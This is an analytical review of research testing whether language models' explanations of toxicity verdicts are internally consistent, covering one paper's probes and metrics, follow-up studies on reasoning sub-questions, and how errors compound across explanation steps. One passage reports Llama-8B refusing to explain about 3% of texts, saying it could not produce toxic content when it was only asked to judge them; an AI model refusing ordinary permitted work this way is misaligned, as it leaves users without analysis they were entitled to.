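
Some of the reasons that models give are not harms. One comment in the data calls a man a bastard who should be "drawn and quartered", and complains that the writer's spouse is about to lose a pension. Llama-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, called the comment toxic and gave four reasons. One was its profanity and violent language. Another was that the writer had "lost faith in everything", which conveyed a despair that readers might find overwhelming. Despair about a pension is not toxic, so a model that later judges this reason insufficient is correcting a mistake in the original list, which included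 a reason that barely supports the verdict.

### What a reason leaves unsaid

Even a strong reason depends on unstated premises. Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, discuss the argument that a man has been swimming because his swimsuit is wet and his hair is plastered down. Many analysts would treat these as two separate reasons, each sufficient. But if an analyst writes out the premise that a wet swimsuit implies a swim, the wet swimsuit becomes half of a linked pair and is no longer sufficient alone. Whether a reason counts as sufficient therefore depends on how much of the argument the analyst writes down.

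"It insults the workers" has the same problem, because it justifies "toxic" only if insults count as toxic. If a model is given only this reason and requests another, it might be rating the insult as too mild, or it might be treating the explanation as incomplete until it states that insults are toxic. Only the first would conflict with the claim that one harm is enough.

The usual way to tell linked from convergent reasons is to suspend one and ask whether the rest still give the conclusion enough support. Yu and Zenker conclude more generally that this requires first judging how strong the reasons are. Wet hair, for example, is weaker evidence if it might come from a shower. Mothilal and colleagues' test of necessity works in the same way, so its result depends on how much support the model treats as enough for a verdict, as well as on how the reasons fit together.

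Context can also defeat a reason that would normally be sufficient. "He called me an idiot in front of the whole shift" contains an insult, but the writer is reporting it. Borg and Bex (2024), in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, show this in formal argumentation, which represents a debate as a network of arguments that attack one another. In one network, argument *D* is enough to defeat argument *A* by attacking it indirectly through argument *B*. When they add an argument *E* that attacks *B*, *A* stands even though *D* has not changed, so whether a reason is sufficient depends on the other arguments available.

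A defender of the norm could reply that a reported insult is not a harm, so it is not an instance of *H*₁. That keeps the definition intact but makes every reason more complicated. "The comment insults the workers" would then include the claim that nothing in the context excuses the insult, and a model could reasonably treat the reason as insufficient until that claim is supported.

### Reasons that explain a harm away

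Reasons for calling a text "non-toxic" often describe its context instead of denying a harm. Another text in Mothilal and colleagues' data summarises an adventure film in which the hero, Indy, agrees to find the Ark before the Nazis do and to beat up as many of them as he can. The text uses a crude phrase for the beating, but Llama-70B called it non-toxic for three reasons: the Nazis are the villains in a historical setting, the phrase is a common idiom, and the tone fits the action-adventure genre.

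The text contains violent language, but the remark about genre explains why it is harmless here. Because the genre accounts for both the violence and the choice of villains, that reason may be sufficient by itself, whereas under the norm no single reason for "non-toxic" is sufficient. A film summary could still contain a slur, so the genre doesn't guarantee that the text is non-toxic, but few everyday reasons guarantee their conclusions.

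The reasons about the setting and the genre also overlap. Both show that the violence belongs to a story about fighting villains, so a model could drop either one and still have a good case. Borg and Bex describe the general pattern, in which two arguments each defeat a third, so each is sufficient to defeat it and neither is necessary. Under Mothilal and colleagues' norm, however, a model makes a mistake if it accepts the shorter list as sufficient.

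Even when no single reason is necessary, a premise that the reasons share may be. In another example from Borg and Bex, one argument derives a conclusion from premises *r* and *s*, and a second derives it from *s* and *t*. Neither argument is necessary, but premise *s* is, because both rely on it. In the film summary, the shared premise is that the text describes a story. Removing one reason at a time would not reveal this, because the remaining reason still depends on the same premise.

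Overlap raises a further problem, for "toxic" as well, because the first prompt asked for non-redundant reasons. Many logicians require the premises of an argument to be minimal, meaning that no smaller selection of them would establish the conclusion. *On Minimality and Consistency Tolerance in Logical Argumentation Frameworks* (Arieli and Strasser, 2020) shows that formal theories can do without this requirement, but it is a natural way to understand "non-redundant". On that reading, three non-redundant reasons cannot each be sufficient, because any one would make the other two redundant. A model that read the instruction this way and gave three reasons for "toxic" would be right to say later that none was enough alone.

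Mothilal and colleagues measure redundancy by similarity of meaning, so they probably meant only that the reasons should not repeat one another. An insult and a threat differ in meaning, so a list can include both without redundancy in this weaker sense, even if either alone would justify the verdict. But the prompt doesn't specify which sense applies, and the two senses lead to opposite answers about whether each reason is enough on its own.

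### Other kinds of verdict

To the extent that the norm fits toxicity, it does so because one harm is supposed to be enough for a verdict of "toxic". Other decisions follow different rules, and the rule for negligence is the reverse of the one for toxicity. To succeed in a typical negligence claim, a claimant must establish that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that there was a loss, and that the breach caused the loss. Each of these reasons is necessary for a verdict of "liable" and none is sufficient, while one missing element is enough for "not liable".

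Doctors diagnose some conditions by counting signs. Suppose a diagnosis requires at least three signs out of five. No single sign is sufficient, and each of a patient's signs is necessary only if the patient has exactly three. A patient with four signs could lose any one of them and still receive the diagnosis.

All three patterns are cases of one formula. If a verdict requires at least *k* of *n* possible factors, the opposite verdict requires at least *n* − *k* + 1 of them to be absent. A comment is toxic if it has at least one of the *n* harms (*k* = 1), so a non-toxic comment must lack all of them. A negligence claim requires every element (*k* = *n*), so it fails if any one is absent.

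| Factors required for the verdict | Example | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | Toxicity, if one harm is enough | Each is sufficient | Every one is necessary |
| All four | Negligence | Every one is necessary | Each is sufficient |
| At least three of five | Diagnosis by counting signs | None is sufficient; each is necessary only if exactly three signs are present | None is sufficient; each is necessary only if exactly three signs are absent |

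Researchers applying the test to other verdicts therefore first need to know whether one reason is enough for the verdict or all are needed. A model that treated every reason as sufficient would meet the norm for "toxic" but would be badly wrong about negligence, which requires all of them.

The appeal to precaution doesn't automatically apply to other cases either. Criminal courts take precautions too, but mainly against convicting innocent people, so they make a guilty verdict harder to reach. Similarly, in content moderation, moderators who worry most about abuse have reason to set a low threshold, whereas those who worry about silencing legitimate complaints, such as the one about the pension, have reason to set a higher one.

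### Which failures are contradictions

Some replies are inconsistent whatever one thinks about toxicity. A reply contradicts itself if it contains both the claim that another reason is needed and the claim that none is. It also contradicts itself if it presents a list of reasons as jointly sufficient and then, by the same standard, treats the full list as insufficient. It is also inconsistent if it treats reason 1 alone as enough but reasons 1 and 2 together as not enough, unless reason 2 weakens reason 1.

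The norm requires more than avoiding contradiction, as a count of the possible answers shows. A list of three reasons contains six smaller selections: three single reasons and three pairs. If a researcher asked whether each selection was enough for the verdict, the model could answer in 2⁶ = 64 ways. If the full list is enough and adding a reason never weakens the case, 18 of these patterns are coherent and the other 46 contain a contradiction. Of the 18, the norm allows only one for "toxic", in which all six selections are enough, and one for "non-toxic", in which none is. The remaining 16 are coherent but violate the norm for either verdict.

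Mothilal and colleagues asked about only half of these selections for any one comment. When a model had given three reasons for "toxic", they asked about each reason alone. Any combination of answers is coherent, because every pair might still be enough. When it had given three reasons for "non-toxic", they asked about each pair, and again any combination is coherent, because every single reason might be too weak. The yes-or-no answers can therefore show that a model departs from the norm, but comparing them cannot reveal a contradiction that would hold under every view of toxicity.

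In Llama-8B's answers about the pension comment, for example, the profanity and violent language needed an additional reason, but the passage about the lost pension, described as conveying frustration and blame, was enough on its own. Mothilal and colleagues regard this as inconsistent. The judgement is strange, since most moderators would rank the two reasons the other way round, but the two answers don't contradict each other.

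A model that accepts one reason as sufficient and then offers another is not contradicting itself, because, as Mothilal and colleagues point out, sufficient does not mean complete. Their prompt asks the model for any additional reasons it has identified. It is hard to reconcile this with their score for individual sufficiency, which falls when the model confidently offers new reasons.

A researcher could rely less on the norm by first asking the model what rule it applies. If the model answers that any insult makes a comment toxic, and that the night-shift comment insults the workers, but then answers that the insult is not enough to make the comment toxic, its last answer contradicts its own rule. Asking about single reasons and pairs of reasons for the same comment would also help, because the answers could reveal a contradiction that holds at any threshold.

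## The three-stage test of toxicity explanations

The norm for single reasons is part of a larger experiment in which Mothilal and colleagues asked four language models to judge the toxicity of thousands of texts and then questioned them about their reasons. The first version of the paper, *Human-Aligned Faithfulness in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025), compared the models' explanations with those a rational human would give under ideal conditions. The final version appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference, and calls the measured quality "argument-based consistency". The new name is more accurate because the experiment doesn't measure faithfulness in the usual sense and no human took part in either version.

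### The prompts

In the first stage, "justify", the model gives its verdict and a list of reasons. The other two stages consist of the follow-up probes. The model sees its full list in "uphold-reasons" and only part of it in "uphold-stance".

All the probes ask whether any additional reason is required, but they differ in the reasons they show and in the kind of additional reason they ask about:

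| Probe | Reasons shown | Additional reason in question | Desired answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reliance | All | One based solely on the text | No |
| External reliance | All | One based on information or context outside the text | No |
| Individual sufficiency (toxic verdicts only) | One | Any | No |
| Individual necessity (non-toxic verdicts only) | All but one | Any | Yes |

If a model gave three reasons for calling the night-shift comment toxic, it would get five follow-up prompts. The first is about whether the model missed anything in the comment itself, and the second is about whether it needs outside context, such as a history of bullying between the shifts. The other three each include only one of its reasons. If the model had called the comment non-toxic, each of these three prompts would leave out one reason instead.

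Each follow-up also asked the model for any other reasons it had identified. Software classified the decision in each reply by keywords and similarity of meaning. Some decisions were hard to classify because they contradicted themselves, for example by accepting that the reasons were sufficient and then adding that more reasons would further justify the verdict. Mothilal and colleagues averaged the similarity scores of such sentences and acknowledge that the effect on their results is unclear.

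### How the test measures confidence

Mothilal and colleagues assume that a model that grasps how its reasons relate to its verdict will give the desired reply with little uncertainty. They therefore calculate a confidence score for every decision and every reason. For a sentence *r* that the model writes in reply to prompt *x*, the score is:

*C*(*r*, *x*) = exp(Σ *s*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i* after the prompt and the preceding tokens, and *s*ᵢ is that token's share of the sentence's meaning. To find the shares, a separate similarity model compares the sentence with and without each token. A token gets a large share if the meaning changes a lot without it. The shares add up to 1.

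For example, if each word in "It insults workers" is one token, with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 and shares 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the confidence is about 0.61. Multiplying the probabilities would give 0.36. The formula is a kind of weighted average (a geometric mean), so a sentence doesn't score lower merely because it is long.

The score depends on how predictable the wording is, which is only loosely related to the model's confidence in the content. When a model could express one reason in several equally good ways, it divides its probability among them and appears less confident than when it uses a stock phrase, even if the reply with the stock phrase misses the point of the question.

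### The six metrics

Two metrics describe the original explanation. *Strength of support* is a weighted average of each reason's confidence (0.8) and its similarity to the text (0.2). *Diversity in support* compares every pair of reasons and is high if the reasons differ in meaning and the model wrote them confidently.

Two more metrics apply to the second stage. *Unused internal information* is high if the model, after seeing its full list of reasons, confidently adds others from the text that differ from those on the list. *Unused external information* applies the same calculation to reasons that draw on outside context. Low values are better for both, because the original list should have been enough.

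The last two metrics, *reason sufficiency* (RS) and *reason necessity* (RN), multiply their ingredients:

RS = *w* × *C*(decision) × (1 − *I*)

RN = *w* × *C*(decision) × *I*′

For RS, the weight *w* is 1 if the model classifies the single reason as sufficient, 0.5 if its decision is doubtful, and 0.1 if it classifies the reason as insufficient. *I* is the informativeness of any new reasons, defined as the average of their confidence and their difference from the model's other original reasons. If the model adds no reasons, *I* is zero and RS is the weighted confidence of the decision.

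RN uses a similar weight, but new reasons raise the score. *I*′ is high if the model confidently supplies a reason close to the one that the prompt left out, as an ideal model would.

RS and RN have different ceilings, so comparing them directly is misleading. Suppose a model writes every sentence with a confidence of 0.7. If it answers the sufficiency probe perfectly and adds nothing, RS is 0.7. If it answers the necessity probe perfectly and restores the missing reason word for word, RN is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

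### One score worked through

On Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, Llama-8B's decisions had an average confidence of 0.584, and its new reasons had an average informativeness of 0.445. Putting these averages into the RS formula gives 0.584 × (1 − 0.445) ≈ 0.32, but the reported average RS is 0.339.

The two figures differ because Mothilal and colleagues calculated RS for each case and then averaged, and the average of several products is not usually the product of the averages. Suppose one reply has a decision score of 0.80 and an informativeness of 0.3, so its RS is 0.80 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56. Another has scores of 0.08 and 0.6, so its RS is 0.08 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.032. The average RS is 0.296, but calculating RS from the average scores gives 0.44 × (1 − 0.45) = 0.242. Llama-8B's gap suggests that the model tended to add less when it called a reason sufficient. The gap could also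 have arisen if the informativeness average left out replies with no new reasons.

The published numbers fit the formula only if Llama-8B's "decision confidence" of 0.584 already includes the weight *w*, so it doesn't mean that the model was 58% sure of its decisions. Llama-8B called the single reason sufficient in 73% of cases. If the rest all had a weight of 0.1, the average weight was about 0.76 and the underlying confidence about 0.77.

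The difference is larger for Llama-70B, whose decision score on the same comments was 0.232. The same calculation puts its underlying confidence at about 0.95. Its score was low because it gave the desired answer, that a single reason was sufficient, in only 16% of cases. RS therefore depends heavily on how often a model gives the desired answer, which the plain percentages show more clearly.

### Models and texts

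The four models were Meta's Llama-3B, Llama-8B and Llama-70B, and Ministral-8B from the French company Mistral. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Llama-70B ran in compressed form to fit the available memory.

Mothilal and colleagues took 1,024 texts from each of five datasets, which makes 20,480 first-stage prompts across the four models:

- Civil Comments consists of online comments that people rated for toxicity.
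- HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and Gab.
- RealToxicityPrompts combines passages from the web with continuations by language models.
- Implicit Toxicity pairs a human-written context with a model's reply, so it can be unclear which of the two a verdict refers to.
- ToxiGen consists of subtly toxic and harmless statements that GPT-3 wrote.

The test used only texts that the datasets' own labels or scores marked as at least mildly toxic. In the datasets with scores, some texts were chosen from just above the midpoint and others from above 0.75. Because of this focus on toxic texts, there were many texts for the sufficiency probe but far fewer for the necessity probe, which applies only to texts the model calls non-toxic.

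Each model gave one reply per prompt, generated with some randomness and limited to 256 tokens, usually fewer than 200 words. Some of the longer lists of reasons may therefore have been cut off.

### What the models answered

The original explanations scored fairly well, with strength of support ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Llama-70B scored highest on every dataset, and Llama-3B always scored higher than Llama-8B. Mothilal and colleagues conclude from the first two metrics that the models produce highly plausible explanations, but they did not ask people to rate the explanations, and strength of support depends mostly on how predictable the wording was. Llama-8B also refused to explain about 3% of the texts, replying that it could not produce toxic content, although the prompt only asked it to judge the texts.

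The models differed much more on the follow-ups. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of replies with the desired answer, followed in brackets by the percentage that did not address the question. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest of the five datasets.

| Model | Full list enough, judging by the text | Full list enough, considering outside context | Single reason enough for "toxic" | Left-out reason needed for "non-toxic" |
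|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 18–41 (9–20) | 13–45 (33–71) | 1–3 (60–75) | 5–7 (75–91) |
| Llama-8B | 46–62 (1–6) | 34–67 (1–3) | 73–81 (0–1) | 12–28 (26–40) |
| Llama-70B | 89–98 (0) | 90–95 (0) | 8–30 (0) | 1–9 (0) |
| Ministral-8B | 0 (38–49) | 0 (62–70) | 0 (51–61) | 44–73 (27–56) |

Llama-70B almost always upheld its full list of reasons, but usually rejected a single reason as insufficient. Llama-8B accepted most single reasons but upheld its full list only about half the time. Llama-3B and Ministral-8B often did not answer the question. For example, after Ministral-8B had labelled as non-toxic a statement that science is a male endeavour, it was asked whether any additional reason was required. It replied that the text was not toxic and added a fourth reason to the three in the prompt.

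A reply like that fails to follow the prompt and gives little evidence of whether the model treats its reasons as sufficient. Most of Llama-3B's third-stage replies are like this, so its average RS of about 0.04 is weak evidence of how it treats single reasons. The score is still good evidence that a moderator could not usefully question the model about them.

The metrics for unused information rank the models in nearly the opposite order. On Civil Comments, unused internal information was 0.634 for Llama-70B and 0.508 for Ministral-8B (lower is meant to be better). But Mothilal and colleagues averaged only over texts for which the model gave new reasons, which were 49 of 1,023 for Llama-70B and all 1,024 for Ministral-8B. If the other 974 texts counted as zero, Llama-70B's average would be about 0.03. Mothilal and colleagues note the small samples and rightly treat Llama-70B as the best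 model on these two metrics, but a reader who looked only at the scores would conclude the opposite.

The range of these scores is also narrow, because a new reason that merely repeats an old one still counts for half its confidence. In one example, Ministral-8B objected that a text was discriminatory and dehumanising towards people with disabilities, then added that it was insensitive and ableist. The second reason nearly repeats the first but still scored 0.34, while the averages across the whole experiment ranged only from about 0.49 to 0.66.

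### A model that always asked for more

The desired answer is "no" in three of the probes and "yes" in the fourth. A model that always answered "yes, an additional reason is required" would fail the first three and pass the fourth without considering any of the reasons.

Ministral-8B came very close to this. It accepted its full list only three times in the entire second stage. On the necessity probe, its desired answers and irrelevant replies add up to 100% on every dataset (73% and 27% on Civil Comments, for instance), so whenever it addressed the question, it asked for another reason. It has the highest average RN of the four models, 0.297, and Mothilal and colleagues write that it clearly outperforms the others on necessity. But they also observe that it mostly asked for more reasons whatever the verdict was. This undermines their claim, because a model that ignored the reasons would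 also get a high score, so the score is not evidence that Ministral-8B understands necessity.

Such habits may be common, though their direction varies. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks. The models instead leaned towards "no" across several tasks in English, German and Polish, regardless of whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. A model with that bias would do well on the first three probes and badly on the necessity probe.

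Asking the question in two opposite forms would expose a model that habitually answers "yes" or habitually answers "no". "Is any additional reason required?" and "Are these reasons enough?" should get opposite answers, so a model that gives the same answer to both is not responding to the reasons. Mothilal and colleagues used only the first form.

Another possible cause is the format of the prompts. Most follow-ups list the reasons by number, and a language model, which writes by predicting what comes next, may continue the list. In two of the replies printed in the paper, Ministral-8B gave its new reason the number 4, continuing from the three in the prompt. Presenting the reasons as a paragraph would show whether the numbering matters.

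### When one reason is enough but the full list is not

Comparing the second stage with the third shows a more serious problem in Llama-8B's answers. On HateXplain, the model accepted a single reason as sufficient in 81% of cases but upheld its full list of reasons in only 46%. It called nearly all of these posts toxic, so both figures describe almost the same texts. In at least roughly a third of cases, therefore, it must have accepted a single reason as sufficient without upholding the full list.

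A model that accepts one reason but not the full list contradicts itself whatever its threshold for toxicity, unless the other reasons weaken the case. The wording of the probes doesn't excuse this contradiction. The sufficiency probe asks about additional reasons of any kind, so a model that answers "none" has also ruled out additional reasons based on the text.

The gap was smaller on the other datasets. On RealToxicityPrompts, for example, Llama-8B accepted 76% of single reasons and 58% of full lists. About a fifth of its verdicts there were "non-toxic", so the figures are less comparable. You can't tell from the percentages on which texts it contradicted itself, but anyone with the replies could count those texts directly.

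Mothilal and colleagues focus on a different contradiction in Llama-8B's replies. The model often answered that no additional reasons were required, then gave some anyway. Without any new reasons, its average RS on Civil Comments would have been its decision score of 0.584, so the additions lowered its average by about two-fifths.

But the prompt invites extra reasons, so these replies need not be contradictions. In one reply about outside context, Llama-70B answered that its original reasons were sufficient, then listed four more that "could be considered", including that the post blamed a victim. This is a reasonable way to follow both parts of the instruction. A cleaner test would ask only for the decision, or ask for new reasons only if the answer was "yes".

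### A model that may be adding up its reasons

Llama-70B's answers changed with the reasons it was given. Its full list of reasons was enough in 89% to 98% of cases when it judged by the text. A single reason was enough for a "toxic" verdict in only 8% to 30% of cases. When the prompt left out one reason for "non-toxic", Llama-70B requested another in at most 9% of cases, so the shortened list was usually enough.

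Mothilal and colleagues interpret the last two results as a failure to understand how individual reasons relate to a verdict. Yet a careful reasoner who combines weak evidence would answer the same way. For example, a moderator who requires any two of three reasons would accept the verdict given all three reasons or any pair, but not given only one. Those answers are coherent but would score low on both sufficiency and necessity.

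Some reasons should be enough on their own, even for a moderator like this. In one example, a text asserted that Muslims have no right to freedom of religion, just like satanists or Nazis. When shown its own reason, that the text denies a whole group a fundamental human right, Llama-8B replied that an additional reason was required and supplied the comparison with satanists and Nazis. Most people who consider the text toxic would probably find the first reason sufficient. If many of the single reasons that Llama-70B rejected were this strong, adding up weak signs would not be a good defence of its answers, but the percentages don't distinguish strong reasons from weak ones.

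The experiment also can't establish that Llama-70B adds up its reasons, because the model received single reasons only for texts it had classified as toxic, and shortened lists only for texts it had classified as non-toxic. It might apply a different rule to each group. If Mothilal and colleagues had also tested shortened lists for the toxic texts, they could have found out whether the same rule explains both results.

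Llama-70B may instead uphold these lists because it accepts anything that looks like a complete list. The sufficiency prompt introduces "a REASON", whereas the others introduce a list, which also contains more text. One test would be to show the model a list of reasons that belongs to a different comment. If the model weighs the reasons, it would request better ones rather than accept the list because of its format. Without that comparison, the high rate of upheld lists is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems.

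Mothilal and colleagues infer from Llama-70B's inconsistent replies that a model's size may not necessarily influence its reasoning. The results only weakly support this. Llama-70B was the only model that addressed the question almost every time, and it upheld its full lists of reasons far more often than the smaller models did. It did worse than Llama-8B only on the probes about partial lists, where the desired answers depend on the norm.

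### How few texts tested necessity

The datasets labelled nearly all the texts toxic, so some models called very few of them non-toxic. On HateXplain, the necessity results come from 10 texts for Llama-8B and only 2 for Ministral-8B. Ministral-8B's figures of 44% desired and 56% irrelevant replies are consistent with only nine replies, four desired and five irrelevant. The paper still reports Ministral-8B's RN to three decimal places, as 0.240, without a margin of error.

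Llama-70B's necessity scores come from larger samples of 38 to 416 texts per dataset, so its tendency to accept shortened lists is well supported. Llama-8B had 212 texts from RealToxicityPrompts but only 19 from ToxiGen.

Many of Ministral-8B's verdicts are also missing from the third stage. Its sufficiency and necessity samples for HateXplain add up to 301 texts, although it had explained all 1,024 in the first stage. For RealToxicityPrompts, they add up to 425 of 1,021. The table of sample sizes doesn't account for the difference.

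The selection of texts also causes a problem that larger samples would not fix. Whenever a model called a text non-toxic, it disagreed with the dataset's label. Sometimes the model was probably right, as with the summary of the Indiana Jones film, but in other cases its reasons were poor. One of Ministral-8B's reasons for accepting the statement about science was that it makes no generalisations about individuals based on their gender, which is a generous reading at best. If a model responds that such a verdict needs more support, this may be because the case is weak, whether or not the left-out reason was necessary. Texts that nearly everybody considers harmless would provide a better test.

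### Checks on the metrics

Mothilal and colleagues ran several sanity checks using Llama-70B's replies on Implicit Toxicity. They altered the data in ways that should raise or lower each metric, then recalculated it. They reported the size of each change as Cohen's *d*, which divides the change by the typical spread of the scores.

| Metric | Alteration | Change in score | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
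| Strength of support | Swap reasons between texts | −17% | 2.53 |
| Diversity in support | Swap reasons between texts | −22% | 1.11 |
| Unused internal information | Remove a quarter of the new reasons, choosing confident and distinct ones | −4% | 0.58 |
| Unused external information | The same | −3% | 0.43 |
| Reason sufficiency | Remove a random quarter of the new reasons | +7% | 0.40 |
| Reason necessity | Replace a quarter of the new reasons with ones from another text | −19% | 2.23 |

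All the scores moved in the expected direction, but the first two results are less informative than they look. When Mothilal and colleagues moved a reason to a different text, they also halved its confidence score, assuming the model would be less confident in it there. Both metrics include confidence, so part of the drop follows from that assumption. The assumption may account for the entire drop in diversity, because reasons borrowed from unrelated texts should normally be more varied.

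The checks on sufficiency included only cases in which the model had given the desired decision. When the model had classed the reason as insufficient, changing the new reasons made no significant difference, because the weight of 0.1 already kept the score low. This confirms that the decision largely determines RS.

These checks show that the formulas respond to changes in their inputs, but they don't test whether a high score identifies a better explanation. Mothilal and colleagues had no benchmark for what they wanted to measure, and they list the lack of such a test as their first limitation.

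A human comparison would help with this, but nobody gave the same prompts to moderators or other readers, so we don't know how often people would accept their own single reasons as sufficient. Many people would probably give an additional reason if they were asked whether one was required and then invited to provide it. Llama-70B's results would look ordinary if careful moderators accepted single reasons only 20% of the time, but a rate of 90% would make those results much better evidence of a fault and would also support the norm itself.

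### Newer models

All four models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The irrelevant replies are the finding least likely to hold for newer models, since Llama-70B already gave almost none. It is harder to predict how a newer model would treat single reasons, because that depends on its standard for toxicity as well as its ability.

No one appears to have published a replication on newer models. One would not be difficult, because the code and data have been public since February 2026 in a release called *ArC* (2026). The six metrics require token probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their most capable models. The percentages of desired answers require only the text of the replies, so researchers could compare those across almost any models, and could add the reversed question and the mismatched lists with little extra work.

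## Reasons behind reasons: sub-questions, explanation trees and argument graphs

The toxicity experiment tested only the reasons given directly for a verdict. Those reasons may depend on further reasons. For example, the claim that the night-shift comment insults the workers depends on how the model interprets "people who are awake". If the model misinterprets that phrase, its verdict can still be right, and a moderator who agrees with the verdict has little reason to check the interpretation.

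*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which two models read the same mammogram. It belonged in category 0 of the BI-RADS scale, meaning that the patient needs further images, but both models described it as normal. MedGemma, Google's medical model, chose category 1, which fits that description but was the wrong answer. The other model chose the correct category even though it contradicted its own description. Across the experiment, a model's answer and its written reasoning were usually both right or both wrong, but the findings it described often did not justify the category it chose.

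### Sub-questions about right and wrong options

Kawabata and Sugawara (2023), in *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension*, built a dataset called RULE to test more systematically whether models that answer correctly also understand the reasons. Its main questions are multiple-choice questions from graduate admission exams that ask the reader to analyse a short argument. For each option, crowdworkers wrote a sentence explaining why it was right or wrong, and the language model InstructGPT then wrote a sub-question. For example, a main question might ask what mistake an argument makes, with one wrong option being that it confuses probability with certainty. The sub-question would then ask what evidence there is that the argument does not make that mistake.

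All the sub-questions under one main question had the crowdworkers' four sentences as answer choices, so a model had to work out which sentence went with which option. Kawabata and Sugawara discarded sub-questions that people could not reliably answer, which left 943 main questions and 3,003 sub-questions. Of the sub-questions, 785 were about correct options and 2,218 about wrong ones.

Their strict consistency score counts a main question as correct only if the model answers it and all its sub-questions correctly. The table gives percentages for humans and for three models that saw five worked examples of the main questions.

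| | Main questions | Sub-questions on correct options | Sub-questions on wrong options | Strict consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 91.5 | 93.0 | 78.9 | 52.9 |
| InstructGPT | 71.8 | 88.4 | 57.1 | 18.2 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 80.3 | 90.0 | 49.4 | 17.7 |
| Flan-UL2 | 58.5 | 88.0 | 57.6 | 16.9 |

The 34.7-point gap between humans and the best model probably overstates any one person's advantage, because each human answer is the majority vote of three people and the filtering removed sub-questions that people found too hard. The score also requires more than internal consistency, because the model's answers must match an answer key and the reasons come from crowdworkers rather than from the model, which might have had a different and equally good reason for rejecting an option.

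The models came close to humans in explaining correct options but did much worse on wrong ones. The wording may have been one cause, since sub-questions about wrong options usually contain a "not". Kawabata and Sugawara therefore removed the sub-question and asked InstructGPT only to match an option to one of the four sentences. It succeeded for 89.7% of correct options and 31.5% of wrong ones, compared with 25% for guessing. They conclude that the model is seriously deficient in understanding why options are wrong.

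The 31.5% is puzzling, though, because InstructGPT scored 57.1% on wrong options with the supposedly harder wording. The matching task may have added its own difficulty. If the model tended to pick the sentence that explained the correct answer, whichever option it was shown, it would score very well on correct options and very badly on the others.

When Kawabata and Sugawara added the reason for the correct option to the prompt, InstructGPT's accuracy on the main questions rose from 72.2% to 91.4%. When they instead added the reasons for rejecting the wrong options, accuracy fell to 66.0%. Those reasons should have helped, since a reader who can rule out three of the four options knows the answer.

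### Choosing by elimination

When a question has only two options, choosing the correct one also determines the incorrect one. A model that names option A as correct in one prompt and as incorrect in another has therefore contradicted itself, which can be detected without an answer key. In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) used this to test GPT-3.5 and several sizes of LLaMA-2 and Falcon on commonsense and science questions. Each prompt included ten worked examples. In half of the conditions, the model also had to reason step by step, and the examples justified one option without discussing the other.

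Every model was less accurate at naming the wrong option than the right one on all four sets of questions, though the gap between the two was smaller for larger models. The smaller models often did worse than guessing, which suggests they had not understood the task.

Random variation in the models' replies does not explain the contradictions. When GPT-3.5 reasoned twice about which option was correct, its two answers agreed in 95.2% to 97.6% of cases, depending on the questions. When it reasoned once about which option was correct and once about which was incorrect, the answers were consistent in only 76.2% to 86.0% of cases. For the largest Falcon model, the corresponding ranges were 90.8% to 95.1% and 69.4% to 79.1%.

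Balepur and colleagues also read samples of the failed explanations. Most contained a reasoning error or argued for the wrong thing, such as explaining why an option was correct when the task was to explain why it was incorrect. Arguing for the wrong thing is partly a failure to follow instructions, like the irrelevant replies in the toxicity experiment.

### Newer models

There appear to be no published results on RULE for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. These models would almost certainly do better, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had already reached near-perfect accuracy by mid-2025 on the logic problems in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025). It would be more interesting to know how often a newer model's correct answer still rests on a faulty step.

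In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, the judge found at least one faulty step in 5.4% of correct answers from Claude Sonnet 5, 9.3% from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 11.5% from GPT-5.4 mini. At these rates, a reader who checked a few answers might find nothing wrong, but the errors would still matter if other decisions depended on the steps.

The format of a question can also hide a bad reasoning step. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), about 11% of GPT-4o's faulty replies to multiple-choice questions had bad reasoning but the right answer, because the right answer was "Something else". A wrong calculation leads to this option when its result matches none of the listed numbers. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) reports justifications, on law-school admission test questions, in which one crucial premise was invented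 and another distorted.

### How failures accumulate

Even a low failure rate matters when an explanation has many parts. Suppose each link, or step from a ground to the claim it supports, holds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* links hold is then *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.95, a chain of three links holds 86% of the time, a chain of ten 60% and a chain of twenty 36%.

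Each added level of reasons usually brings more links to a tree than to a chain. An explanation with three reasons, each resting on three sub-reasons, has 12 links. If each link holds 95% of the time, all 12 hold only 54% of the time. For the whole tree to hold 90% of the time, each link would have to hold 99.1% of the time.

RULE's results fit this arithmetic closely. Each main question has 3.18 sub-questions on average, and InstructGPT answered 71.8% of main questions and 65.3% of all sub-questions correctly. If errors were independent, its strict consistency score would be about 0.718 × 0.653³·¹⁸, or 18.5%. The measured score was 18.2%. For humans, the same calculation gives 49.8%, and the measured score was 52.9%. Most of the 35-point gap between humans and InstructGPT therefore comes from gaps of 17 to 20 points on individual questions, which compound when the accuracies are multiplied,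 and isn't evidence of a separate inability to keep a set of answers consistent.

In other settings, the independence assumption can be badly wrong. If one misreading breaks several links at once, the failures cluster in fewer explanations, and more explanations have no broken links. If we know only that each of ten links holds 95% of the time, the chance that they all hold could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

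The formula also holds only if the verdict needs every link. If a verdict instead has three reasons, each of which is sufficient alone and independently survives 60% of the time, at least one survives 94% of the time. Adding convergent reasons therefore makes an argument more robust, although adding levels makes it more fragile.

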